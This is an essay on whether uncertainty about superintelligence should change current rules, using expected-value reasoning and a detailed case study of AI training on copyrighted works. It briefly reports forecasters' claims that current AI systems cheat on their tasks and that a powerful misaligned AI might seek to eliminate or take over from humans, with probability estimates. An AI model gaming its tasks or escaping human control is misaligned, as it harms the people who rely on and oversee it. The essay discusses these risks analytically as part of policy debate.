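# Should Uncertainty About Superintelligence Change Today's Rules, Institutions and Behaviour?

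## The expected futures and how they bear on a present choice

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying, and forecasters expect it anywhere from next year to the next century. They disagree as widely about its effects: wealth for nearly everyone, wealth for a few, the end of human control over human affairs, or changes that courts, parliaments and labour markets can absorb as they absorbed electricity.

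Many of today's rules and institutions will still be in place when we find out whether superintelligence arrives. A patent lasts twenty years. Copyright in most countries lasts fifty or seventy years after the author's death. Someone who starts paying into a pension at thirty hopes to draw on it in the 2060s. Some people who take superintelligence seriously want to rewrite such arrangements now, while others think it reckless to scrap a working rule because of a guess, and a few say the rules no longer matter. Each view may be right about some rules and wrong about others. Working out which view fits a particular rule takes some facts about the forecasts and a little decision theory.

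People who give different dates for superintelligence often mean different things by it. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen excludes from his definition tasks at which humans already perform almost as well as possible, such as noughts and crosses, and treats poetry and other matters of taste as borderline. He distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which learns to do nearly all intellectual tasks about as well as an intelligent person, or better. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), also uses a far more demanding standard than AGI: a system that, with its own laboratories and factories, could advance technology by a century in a single year. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside.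 Hikers on the plain can see it and pack for it, but once the mist starts to thicken they cannot agree on whether they are inside it.

### Four futures

In a future of shared abundance, superintelligence makes most goods very cheap and nearly everyone benefits. Elon Musk expects something like this, which is why he says people need not save for retirement. The argument is that once machines can do research, design and (through robots) physical work, the number of able people no longer limits what an economy can produce, and prices fall towards the cost of energy and materials. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, an expert panel suggested that rapid progress might mean over a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine cannot now eradicate and a ten-year rise in life expectancy, though such totals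 and averages don't show who would benefit.

Concentrated abundance is a future of vast wealth held by the few who own or control the AI systems. Alexander, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027* (2025) with Daniel Kokotajlo and others, has described something close to it as the default. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), he wrote that if developers manage to align superintelligence, so that it pursues the goals they intend, power goes to a few technology oligarchs and government officials. Power concentrates in this future because an obedient superintelligence obeys particular people. Most people now get their share of what an economy produces through wages, but these shrink as machines undercut human labour, and the income goes to whoever owns the machines.

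In his later essay, Alexander is less worried about the political side. A company that wanted to make its chief executive a dictator would need the alignment team and the security staff to join the plot, which he compares to a hospital boss persuading doctors to kill his enemies through medical errors. He worries more about a government plot, but thinks that even then a ruler with a secure position in a world of plenty would have little reason to be brutal. This addresses only cruelty, since people could live comfortably under such a ruler without owning anything or having any say in decisions.

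Catastrophe is a future in which advanced AI leads to human extinction or permanent loss of control over our affairs. The usual argument, which Alexander also gives, is that values like ours are a tiny fraction of those a mind could have. Humans would be an obstacle to a powerful system with different values, and present systems already cheat on their tasks. As evidence against catastrophe, he cites the surprising friendliness of today's language models, and experiments in which training a model to be good or bad in one respect shifts the rest of its behaviour in the same direction. He estimates a 20% chance that the first AI systems too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate us. If they do not, he sees a 30% chance that human prospects suffer permanent damage by some other route, such as a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war along the way. The combined chance of either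 outcome is 44%, although part of the second figure covers outcomes that are not catastrophes in the strict sense and belong under other headings.

Nielsen thinks science is likely, sooner or later, to discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple procedures that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage, and that superintelligence would speed up their discovery. If he is right, solving alignment would not remove the danger, because even an obedient system could help people find these recipes.

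The last possibility is an ordinary future, in which AI changes society at a pace that existing institutions can follow. Its best-known defenders are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats AI as a transformative tool, like electricity or the internet, whereas both utopians and pessimists picture something closer to a new species. On this view, adoption is the slow step, because firms have to reorganise, regulators have to be satisfied, and workers have to learn what AI can and cannot do. Even Alexander, who expects superintelligence, grants much of this. Personal computers were invaluable in most jobs about twenty years before they were present in most jobs, and he gives only even odds that AI able to do 90% of knowledge work will be doing half of it within ten years.

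Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean dull or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that the framework is correct unless and until the trend breaks, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems. He adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

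### Forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Within a week, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecast dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

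Less than three months earlier, the forecasters' most aggressive model had given an acceleration this large by November a probability of under 4%. Their dates have also moved in both directions. An earlier revision, covered in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, pushed their forecast for superintelligence back to 2034. Then the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. These are different milestones, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but a legislature that had fitted a law to any one of them would have wanted to amend it within the year.

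Karthik Tadepalli (2026) at first endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* he reconsiders the conclusions people drew from them. METR measured how far AI is automating AI research, which is separate from whether an automated researcher can go on to master everything else. Sceptics have always seen that second step as the obstacle, because gathering data about other fields is slow. Tadepalli also doubts the size of the effect. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to twelve times faster. He calculates that even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a gain of about 1.3 times on the same assumptions. His first objection seems stronger, since it holds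 even if METR's numbers are right.

Other forecasts fall in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives the superhuman researcher a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Alexander gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He wrote before the November evidence and might now shorten his forecast. But he gave such a wide range mainly because well-informed people disagree and none of them can be sure of seeing more clearly than the rest, which is still true.

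Faster forecasts of AI capabilities have generally been more accurate. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions of what AI systems could do with eighteen months of progress. He found that nearly everyone had underestimated it, especially superforecasters (people with an exceptional record on geopolitical questions) and the general public. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a well-known 2021 forecast by Kokotajlo and found that its technical predictions held up but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Whether abundance is shared or concentrated is largely a political question, so it is the kind of question on which forecasters have been least accurate.

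Estimates of risk differ even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares estimates from a panel of human experts and four leading AI models of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median of four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

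The institute contrasts these with a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (David DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey in which dozens of current and former US officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more.

Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions asked. The institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. That includes a pandemic that kills that many people even if humanity recovers, but excludes a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using a much broader definition, and they judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk carry at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within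 five years. None of these numbers is a direct estimate of the probability of catastrophe as defined above. A reasonable person could put that probability anywhere from about 2% to 25% over the next few decades, and some well-informed people put it higher.

### When a future bears on a choice

With estimates this far apart it helps to know which of them a given decision depends on. A future bears on a choice only if the options do better or worse in it. Suppose a legislature must decide whether to replace a rule. For each future, take the value of replacing the rule minus the value of keeping it and call the difference *d*. Multiply each difference by the probability *p* of that future, and add the results:

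expected gain = *p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + *p*₃*d*₃ + *p*₄*d*₄

Decision theorists call such a sum an expected value. Any future in which the two options turn out equally well has a *d* of zero and adds nothing to the sum, however likely or bad it is. The probabilities of the other futures do matter, and they depend on how long the choice will have effects. An ordinary future is much more likely over the life of a five-year subsidy than over that of a copyright that will run into the next century.

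The sum leaves out time. If the legislature can pass the same reform in ten years, it may do better to wait and learn more. The value of keeping a choice open in this way is called option value. It is lower if a deadline will pass in the meantime, and higher when a mistake would be harder to undo. A legislature can quickly repeal a reporting duty, but if it tries to take back a property right, the owners will fight it in court for years.

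Ord warns of two ways to misuse uncertainty. One is to pick whichever date suits you because the experts have not ruled it out, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. The other is to wait for the experts to agree. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events begin, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. He wants governments to prepare for an early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because that is when they will be least ready.

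### The "either way" argument

One argument would make this analysis unnecessary. On this view, superintelligence will either kill us, so today's rules will not matter, or make us rich, so nobody will need what the rules protect. A small version of the argument came up in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *AI 2027*, where a commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against advanced AI arriving early. He conceded that the bet could not work for people certain that doom or utopia would soon follow, and called their view "super extreme".

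In terms of the sum, the argument amounts to setting *d* to zero in both catastrophe and abundance. If so, only the ordinary future, with its probability and its *d*, can affect the answer. Someone who believes both halves of the argument should therefore choose as if AI were a normal technology, and keep or change the rule on its everyday merits. Indifference follows only for a person who gives the ordinary future no chance at all over the whole period in which the rule will matter, and few forecasters do. By Ord's account, even Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026, left a one-in-ten chance that AI would not match top experts until after 2050.

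For many rules the premises are false as well. Some rules affect which future we get. Laws on testing, liability or the speed of development may raise or lower the chance of catastrophe, and the economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have modelled how much delay or danger would be justified. Other rules affect who owns what in that future. "We grow rich" covers two futures that may differ little except in ownership, and a person with shares in an AI company, or a legal claim on its profits, would be in a very different position under concentrated abundance from a person with neither. If a rule affects neither the outcome nor ownership, as with a standard for plug sockets, the "either way" argument is harmless, and the rule can be judged by its effects in the ordinary future.

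### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Abundance has a 30% chance, catastrophe 10% and an ordinary future 60%. A reform passed now gains 6 units in abundance, makes no difference in catastrophe, and loses 1 unit in an ordinary future, where the old rule was working. If the legislature waits until it knows which future it is in, it will pass the reform only in abundance, and will gain 5 units instead of 6 because it starts late.

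| | Abundance (30%) | Catastrophe (10%) | Ordinary future (60%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reform now | +6 | 0 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Wait, then decide | +5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Wait, but reform has become impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Acting now is worth 0.3 × 6 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.2, which is better than doing nothing. If the reform will still be possible later, waiting is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the legislature should wait, even though it expects the reform to do good on balance and knows that delay will reduce the benefit. If the reform will be impossible later, perhaps because the people it would restrain have grown too powerful, waiting is worth nothing and the legislature should act at once. When the legislature is unsure, it should wait only if the chance that the reform will still be possible is above 80%, because 80% of 1.5 is 1.2.

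The 10% chance of catastrophe has almost no effect on this choice. Reforming now beats never reforming whenever abundance is more than a sixth as likely as an ordinary future, whatever the chance of catastrophe. Two people who disagree about the risk of extinction can therefore agree about this reform. That changes if the reform itself alters the chance of catastrophe. Suppose catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units on the same scale, and the reform makes it less likely by a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction alone is worth 1 unit, nearly as much as everything else the reform does. If the reform makes catastrophe more likely by the same amount, most of the reform's value disappears.

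### Four responses

A legislature, or anyone else responsible for a rule, can leave it alone. This makes sense when the options lead to different results only in an ordinary future and the current rule works there, or when waiting would do little harm and the choice will stay open. Changing the rule outright makes sense when the new version is better in the likely futures anyway, or when a deadline is close and delay would mean losing the chance to change it.

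The legislature can also change the rule and attach an expiry clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress passed the US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and the ban lapsed in 2004. An expiry clause limits the harm if the change turns out to be wrong. In the invented example, suppose that the reform lapses in an ordinary future before it has done all its damage, and that the legislature renews it in a future of abundance. Acting now is then better than waiting as long as the damage stays below half a unit. The date is hard to choose because, with a range like Ord's, from three years to a hundred, any single date is likely to be too early or too late. People who profit from the rule will also lobby to keep it whichever future arrives.

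Under a trigger clause, by contrast, the legislature adopts a provision now that takes effect only when a stated event occurs. American unemployment insurance has one that automatically lengthens benefits once a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. In the example, a trigger that fired if and only if abundance arrived would be worth at least the 1.5 units that waiting is worth, even if no later legislature could pass the reform. It also meets Mowshowitz's test that a plan should not depend on superintelligence either arriving or failing to arrive in 2027.

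Much then depends on the wording. A law that came into force "when AGI exists" would immediately be disputed in court, since, as Ord notes, a piece in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that current systems already qualify. Unemployment, the share of national income that goes to wages, or the rate of economic growth would make better triggers because statisticians already measure them, though each could change for reasons unrelated to AI. A later legislature can also repeal the clause before it takes effect, and in concentrated abundance, the people with the most to lose from the clause might have the most influence over that legislature.

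## Whether AI companies may train on copyrighted works

A company trains a language model by fitting it to enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright. Novelists, newspapers and publishers want the companies to ask permission, or at least to pay, and have gone to courts and parliaments to make them do so. The companies and some scholars argue, in part, that AI may soon determine which country leads the world, or write better than any novelist, so disputes over royalties should not delay its development.

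### What training copies, and why the law is unsettled

A US Justice Department court brief of 1 September 2026, the subject of The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), describes how a language model is trained and used. A developer collects and stores the works, then copies them again and converts the copies into numbers that represent the meanings of words and how they relate. The model learns patterns in language from these numbers. Once trained, it answers a user by predicting the likeliest text. A developer can get into legal trouble for taking books from a pirate site, copying them to train a model, or selling a model that reproduces their text. Arguments about AI's future mostly concern the copying done for training.

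Anyone who copies a protected work normally needs the owner's permission. The main American exception is fair use, which permits some copying without it. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) lists the factors judges weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for the original. Judges are more lenient when the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that the copier makes something new out of the work. Nobody can be sure in advance how a judge will weigh these factors, and American officials disagree about it. Whitford (2026) reports in *Trump administration escalates AI training defense with US court statement* that the administration dismissed a conflicting report from the US Copyright Office as "threadbare".

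The European Union has an opt-out rule rather than a fair use doctrine. Developers may train on protected works unless the owner has objected. According to The Next Web's *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (2026), the EU's AI Act also holds any provider that sells in Europe to European copyright standards, wherever the training took place.

### OpenAI and competition with China

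In March 2025 OpenAI (2025) told the US government that American industry was approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake it by 2030. It complained of "copyright arbitrage", arguing that American statutes do not clearly protect training and that Europe's opt-out rule shrinks the supply of data. Chinese developers, it said, will probably ignore American and European rules and probably have all the same data already, so restrictions would hold back American laboratories and do little for copyright owners. The company also called fair use for AI "a matter of national security", in a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy* (2025). The Justice Department took up the same theme in its brief eighteen months later.

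OpenAI seems mostly right about Chinese practice. An analysis in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's use of Anna's Archive, a vast library of pirated books, would technically break China's own rules on training data. It concludes that the Communist Party cares more about models breaking its speech codes than about copyright. Just Security, a similar site, published a warning that hasty rulings could cede to China the lead in AI and the power to shape future norms on intellectual property.

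But a legislature could make developers pay for books without letting owners refuse. American developers would then still have the books, and the duty to pay would hurt them only by using up money they could have spent on better models. Even if owners did refuse, the damage might be modest by OpenAI's own account of progress, in which a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that formula, losing a tenth of its resources would reduce a model's intelligence by about 15% of the amount that doubling them would add. The loss would be larger if the missing tenth were the best text, as books may well be. The Justice Department claims only that paid licences would "at least hamper innovation", and takes no position on whether they are feasible.

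The department's brief also argues that only the largest technology companies could afford licence fees, so requiring payment would leave them with an oligopoly. If so, strict copyright would make concentrated abundance a little more likely. Setting the fee as a share of revenue would avoid most of this problem, since a start-up with no revenue would owe nothing. The appeal to competition also depends on the premise that faster American development is good, which many people who fear catastrophe would dispute.

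### An argument from the purpose of copyright

In *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib make an argument that does not depend on there being a foreign rival. They begin with why copyright exists. An idea is a non-rival good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others. A novel may take years to write but costs almost nothing to copy, so without protection, competitors would sell it for the price of the paper and the author could not recover the cost of writing it. Copyright lets the author charge for the book, but some people who would have enjoyed it then go without, and later writers cannot build on it freely. The US Constitution allows Congress to accept these drawbacks in order to "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". Goldstein and Salib therefore judge any proposed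 right by whether it would lead to more or fewer new ideas in the long run.

They then apply the question to training. Anyone who wants to read a book would still have to pay for a copy, but they reject a further right to stop a company from training on it. If Anthropic's model Claude writes bad poetry, people who like poetry will go on buying it from poets, who need no protection against a bad competitor. If Claude writes good poetry at roughly a cent a poem, plenty of poems will be written without poets, whom the state protected in order to get poems written. They argue that a right against training doesn't produce more good poetry in either case.

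They give protein structures as an example of a field where this has already happened. Working out one structure used to take a laboratory months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold does it in minutes, so giving scientists a monopoly on the new structures they find would no longer serve much purpose. They thought literature was different in 2025, because models still wrote far worse than the best humans, especially at the length of a novel.

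The trouble with the argument is that a model can write worse than a human and still take the human's readers, because it is quicker and costs them almost nothing. Dai and colleagues cite studies of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, which found that traffic fell significantly after ChatGPT and similar models arrived. They also cite a field experiment in which the AI summaries on Google's search page drew visitors away from the publishers whose pages they summarised. Neither result requires the model to write better than people do. Readers of serious poetry may well keep reading human poets, but people who want a recipe or the gist of a news story have less reason to stay with human writers. If publishers then stop producing news, the model will have no news to summarise.

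### When AI can match any style but invent none

Goldstein and Salib raise an exception to their own argument. If AI outperformed human poets in every existing style but could not invent a new one, poetry would advance only when a human invented a style. Machines would be using that style within days, so nobody would have a financial reason to invent one, and the art would stagnate. They also allow that AI might innovate as well as humans do but at great expense. In that case, a right to stop others from copying might still be needed to pay for human inventions, machine inventions or both.

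They doubt that either situation will last. They expect AI systems to innovate as they reach the frontier of science and the arts, and note that OpenAI's price for a given amount of text fell by 99% between 2023 and 2025. The evidence that AI systems can innovate has grown since they wrote. The Justice Department's brief cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which is hard to describe as imitation. But it is easier to train a model to innovate in mathematics than in poetry, because a developer can check a proof and reward the model for getting it right, and no comparable check exists for a new style.

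If the exception held, Goldstein and Salib would protect only works that were provably novel, much as patent law does. Most books would fail that test. Examiners would also have to decide whether a poem is new, which seems harder than deciding whether a valve is.

Goldstein and Salib ultimately think contracts could pay for creative work without any such right. AI companies already pay people to label or write training data, and increasingly hire people with scarce expertise. A company that needed new styles could hire people to invent them, and Goldstein and Salib expect the wages to be high. Contracts could also pay for what the AI itself writes. Walt Whitman wrote *Leaves of Grass* for millions of readers, but Claude could write millions of works of that standard for one or two readers each, and a subscription of $20 a month would cover the cost.

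Contracts work well for things a company cannot otherwise get. Publishers have sold developers access to live news and paywalled pages, and as the Justice Department observes, they can go on doing so whether or not training is fair use. But if anyone may train on a published poem, a company can learn its style for the price of a paperback, and the poet has nothing left to sell. She could show the poem to companies before publishing it, but they can't tell what it is worth until they read it, and by then they know the style. Companies could avoid this problem by commissioning work in advance, but they would then have a strong incentive to keep it secret from rivals, and the public would lose the free circulation of ideas that Goldstein and Salib want to protect.

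For artists who lose their living altogether, they favour a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. They prefer it to royalties for three reasons. Copyright would help writers but not the customer service staff whom chatbots are replacing, it would put the cost on AI companies and so slow AI down, and it would keep people from using works that could be free. These are good reasons for not treating copyright as welfare. But a basic income pays a poet the same whether or not she writes, so it replaces her income but not her incentive to write. And if lawmakers remove royalties first, writers will have to trust a later legislature to introduce the payments.

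### Consent and fairness

Many authors object more to not being asked than to the economics. They point out that the models could not have become so good without their work, which the companies took. Goldstein and Salib grant these facts but deny that they create a legal claim. They argue that Anthropic's janitors, the accountants at its chip supplier and the parents of its engineers contributed too, and none of them gets a share of the profits. Copyright law also lets people profit from one another's ideas without paying for them. David Bowie and Nirvana drew on the Velvet Underground, whose albums sold badly, but owed the band no royalties.

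The janitors and accountants, however, agreed to work for a wage and can leave if it is too low, while the authors never agreed to the use of their books. The music example is closer, but Bowie took a style, which copyright has never covered, whereas a developer copies whole books to train a model on them. The courts have to decide whether that copying should count, so the comparison cannot settle the question.

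Goldstein and Salib have a better reply. No court had ever ruled on training, so authors could not have relied on a right against it, and Anthropic could not have relied on being free to do it. This may defeat a claim that the companies broke a known rule, but it is a weaker reply to authors who are writing now and want some say over whether their next book is used for training.

### Giving up a right for a future that may not come

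A novelist who starts a book in 2027 may publish it in 2030 and hope to earn income from it until 2040. On the forecasts described earlier, superintelligence might arrive before she finishes the book or long after she dies. Suppose a legislature lets AI companies train on all copyrighted works without paying because it expects machines to soon write as well as she does. If they don't, she will have lost a source of income while readers still needed her to write.

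A writer's loss from unpaid training depends on which future arrives. Under shared abundance, she hardly needs the money, and free training will have done some good if it brought abundance sooner. In a catastrophe, royalties are worthless, and the rule matters only if it changed how fast or how carefully companies built AI. In an ordinary future, which someone like Narayanan considers more likely than not, her income and her reason to write matter about as much as they do today. Under concentrated abundance, a right to a continuing share of AI revenue might be one of the few claims on the new wealth held by people who own no AI company, although it would help only those who had published something. A single payment for past works would be worth much less.

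The prospect of superintelligence supports free training less than it first appears, because whether to allow it matters most in futures where human writing or ownership is still important. Goldstein and Salib, however, would let authors keep their ordinary copyright as long as people write better than AI. In an ordinary future, authors would then lose only licence fees for training, which hardly existed before ChatGPT.

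### What economic models add

Goldstein and Salib compare a world where AI writes badly with one where it writes well. Economists have modelled what happens in between, when AI is useful but still needs new human work to learn from.

In *Generative AI and Copyright* (2024), Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang model how the quality of AI and the supply of human work affect each other over time. They find that letting developers train on works without paying creators benefits everyone, including creators, when existing training data is plentiful. When data is scarce, free training can hurt both creators and consumers, because AI then depends on new works and unpaid creators produce fewer of them. Free training may then be the better rule only if the law gives AI output little protection. The best rule can therefore change as developers use up existing text.

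Dai and colleagues argue that free training and strict property rights both fail. Free training leaves creators unpaid. Under strict rights, the few AI companies that buy training data can push down its price. In their model, the company sets prices first, and creators then choose how much effort to make.

As a simpler, invented example, suppose each unit of quality in a writer's work is worth 10 to an AI company, and reaching quality *q* costs the writer *q*²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last. Their joint gain is highest at a quality of 10, where the last unit costs as much as it is worth. But if the company sets a price *p* for each unit, the writer stops at quality *p*. The company's profit, (10 − *p*) × *p*, is highest when *p* is 5, so the writer produces half the ideal quality. The joint gain falls from 50 to 37.5, although the writer owns the work outright and sells it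 willingly. If training is free, *p* is zero and the company gives the writer no reason to improve the work.

Dai and colleagues also find a less expected "originality penalty". In their model, the company wants representative data, so it underpays the most original creators most, relative to what would be best for society. Goldstein and Salib predict high wages for true innovators, but if Dai and colleagues are right, the market would tend to do the opposite. Over time, a "curse of precision" follows. As the AI model improves, human creators rely on it more and their work becomes more alike. Training on this more uniform work then makes the AI model worse, even with a steady supply of new human material.

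As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains with the AI company on behalf of all creators and pays each one according to what their work adds. In the invented example, it could offer quality 10 for a total payment of 70. The company would keep 30 instead of 25, and the writer would earn 20 after costs instead of 12.5. The proposal assumes that the intermediary knows how much effort each creator made and how much it was worth. No real collecting society knows this, and Dai and colleagues call the proposal a benchmark, not a finished policy. The results are theoretical, so they indicate the direction of each effect but not its size. They also assume that AI will keep needing human work. A superintelligence that could invent its own styles would break the loop behind the curse of precision, but it would not improve creators' pay.

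### What courts and governments have done

In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in San Francisco held that fair use covered the books Anthropic had bought and trained on but not those it had downloaded from pirate websites. That September the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million titles. Days after the *Bartz* ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge in the same court found that Meta's training was fair use even though its books came from pirate sites. He stressed that the authors might have won with better evidence.

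On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on AI training, in a case about a legal research tool. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions in which editors summarise each point of law in a short "headnote". Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a rival that answered plain-language questions with passages from the opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, many with questions based on headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use.

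Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote, because the system used them only in training. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court regarded training as an intermediate step towards a competing product and called the use "minimally transformative at best". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the judges distinguished earlier cases that the copiers had won. Google had scanned whole libraries to build a search tool that could send readers to the books, and software companies had copied code because they could not otherwise make programs work together. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions but used the headnotes to save time, and the court wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying".

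The ruling has clear limits. Ross's system was not generative and only returned passages from existing opinions, and Ross advertised it as a direct alternative to Westlaw. The court left open whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly would qualify for copyright. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expect other litigants to test its reasoning almost at once. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights-holders' group, treats the ruling as a warning to those defendants. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Much will depend on how later judges describe the purpose of a chatbot.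 A model that writes novels after training on novels looks rather like Ross, but the same model also writes software and answers medical questions.

The court did not reason from superintelligence, although Ross had asked it to consider more than headnotes. In March 2026, Ross told the judges that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Law360's *4 Key Takeaways From 3rd Circ. Arguments Over AI Training* reports that the hearing "did not turn on futuristic hypotheticals", and Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The Justice Department looked further ahead, but only to military uses, scientific breakthroughs and foreign competition.

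Britain has not yet decided on a rule. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out rule, and musicians and writers campaigned against it. On 18 March 2026 ministers announced that it was no longer their preferred option. In a letter to a minister in October (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026), Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, said the government had yet to set out what it would do instead. She asked about labels for AI-made content, digital replicas of performers, support for collective licensing, and which department was in charge. She was concerned about artists' livelihoods and control over their work in the next few years. Australia has had a similar argument. Its Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the possibility of an exception for training in August 2025, and the attorney-general ruled it out that October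 after creators protested.

### Whether these decisions can be undone

A legislature can reverse a ban on unlicensed training more easily than it can reverse permission. If it lifts a ban, companies can train on the same books, though the country will have lost some time and perhaps some companies to other countries. If it withdraws permission, it can restrict new models and make companies pay for old ones through a levy, but it cannot easily remove what a finished model has learned. The only known reliable way to remove a single book's influence is to train the model again without it, and if the developer has published the model for download, copies will survive any court order.

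American judges can order the destruction of infringing copies, and The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models when it sued in 2023. A judge might hesitate to order that for a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models. The ruling came too late to matter much to Ross, which had closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. Congress could still overturn the rule for Ross's successors. Britain and Australia have formally kept their choice open, but companies elsewhere continue to train on British and Australian books, so a refusal would prevent less each year.

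A legislature can postpone a decision about payment more easily than one about permission. If it is unsure about the future, it could let training continue, require developers to record which works they use, and set a fee once it knows whether human writers still need one. This works only if the companies remain willing or obliged to pay. If AI creates abundance but concentrates it in a few companies before the fee is set, authors will be seeking payment from some of the most powerful organisations in the world.

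## Whether to keep copyright when machines create cheaply

In April 2025 Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, posted "delete all IP law" on the site, now called X, and its owner, Elon Musk, replied "I agree". IP is intellectual property, which includes copyright, patents and trade marks. ABA Journal's *Why Musk and Dorsey want to 'delete all IP law'* links the exchange to the disputes over AI training. Abolition would settle those disputes in the AI companies' favour, but it would also let anyone sell copies of a new film on the day it came out. Tiffany Li, a law professor quoted in the article, calls the idea "a bit ridiculous". She accepts that the law may be too strict in places, but she expects people would create less without it and thinks other countries might stop enforcing American rights in return.

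### Lemley's case for weaker rights

Ten years earlier, Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, made a much more careful argument in *IP in a World Without Scarcity* (2015). He begins with the internet, which cut the cost of copying and delivering a song to almost nothing and separated the people who make songs from the companies that used to press and ship them. He then extends the pattern to physical goods and services. A 3D printer can make an object from a digital design, a synthetic biology company can make a gene from an uploaded sequence, and a general-purpose robot can perform a service once someone has programmed it. In each case, most of the value is in the design, and production costs little more than the materials.

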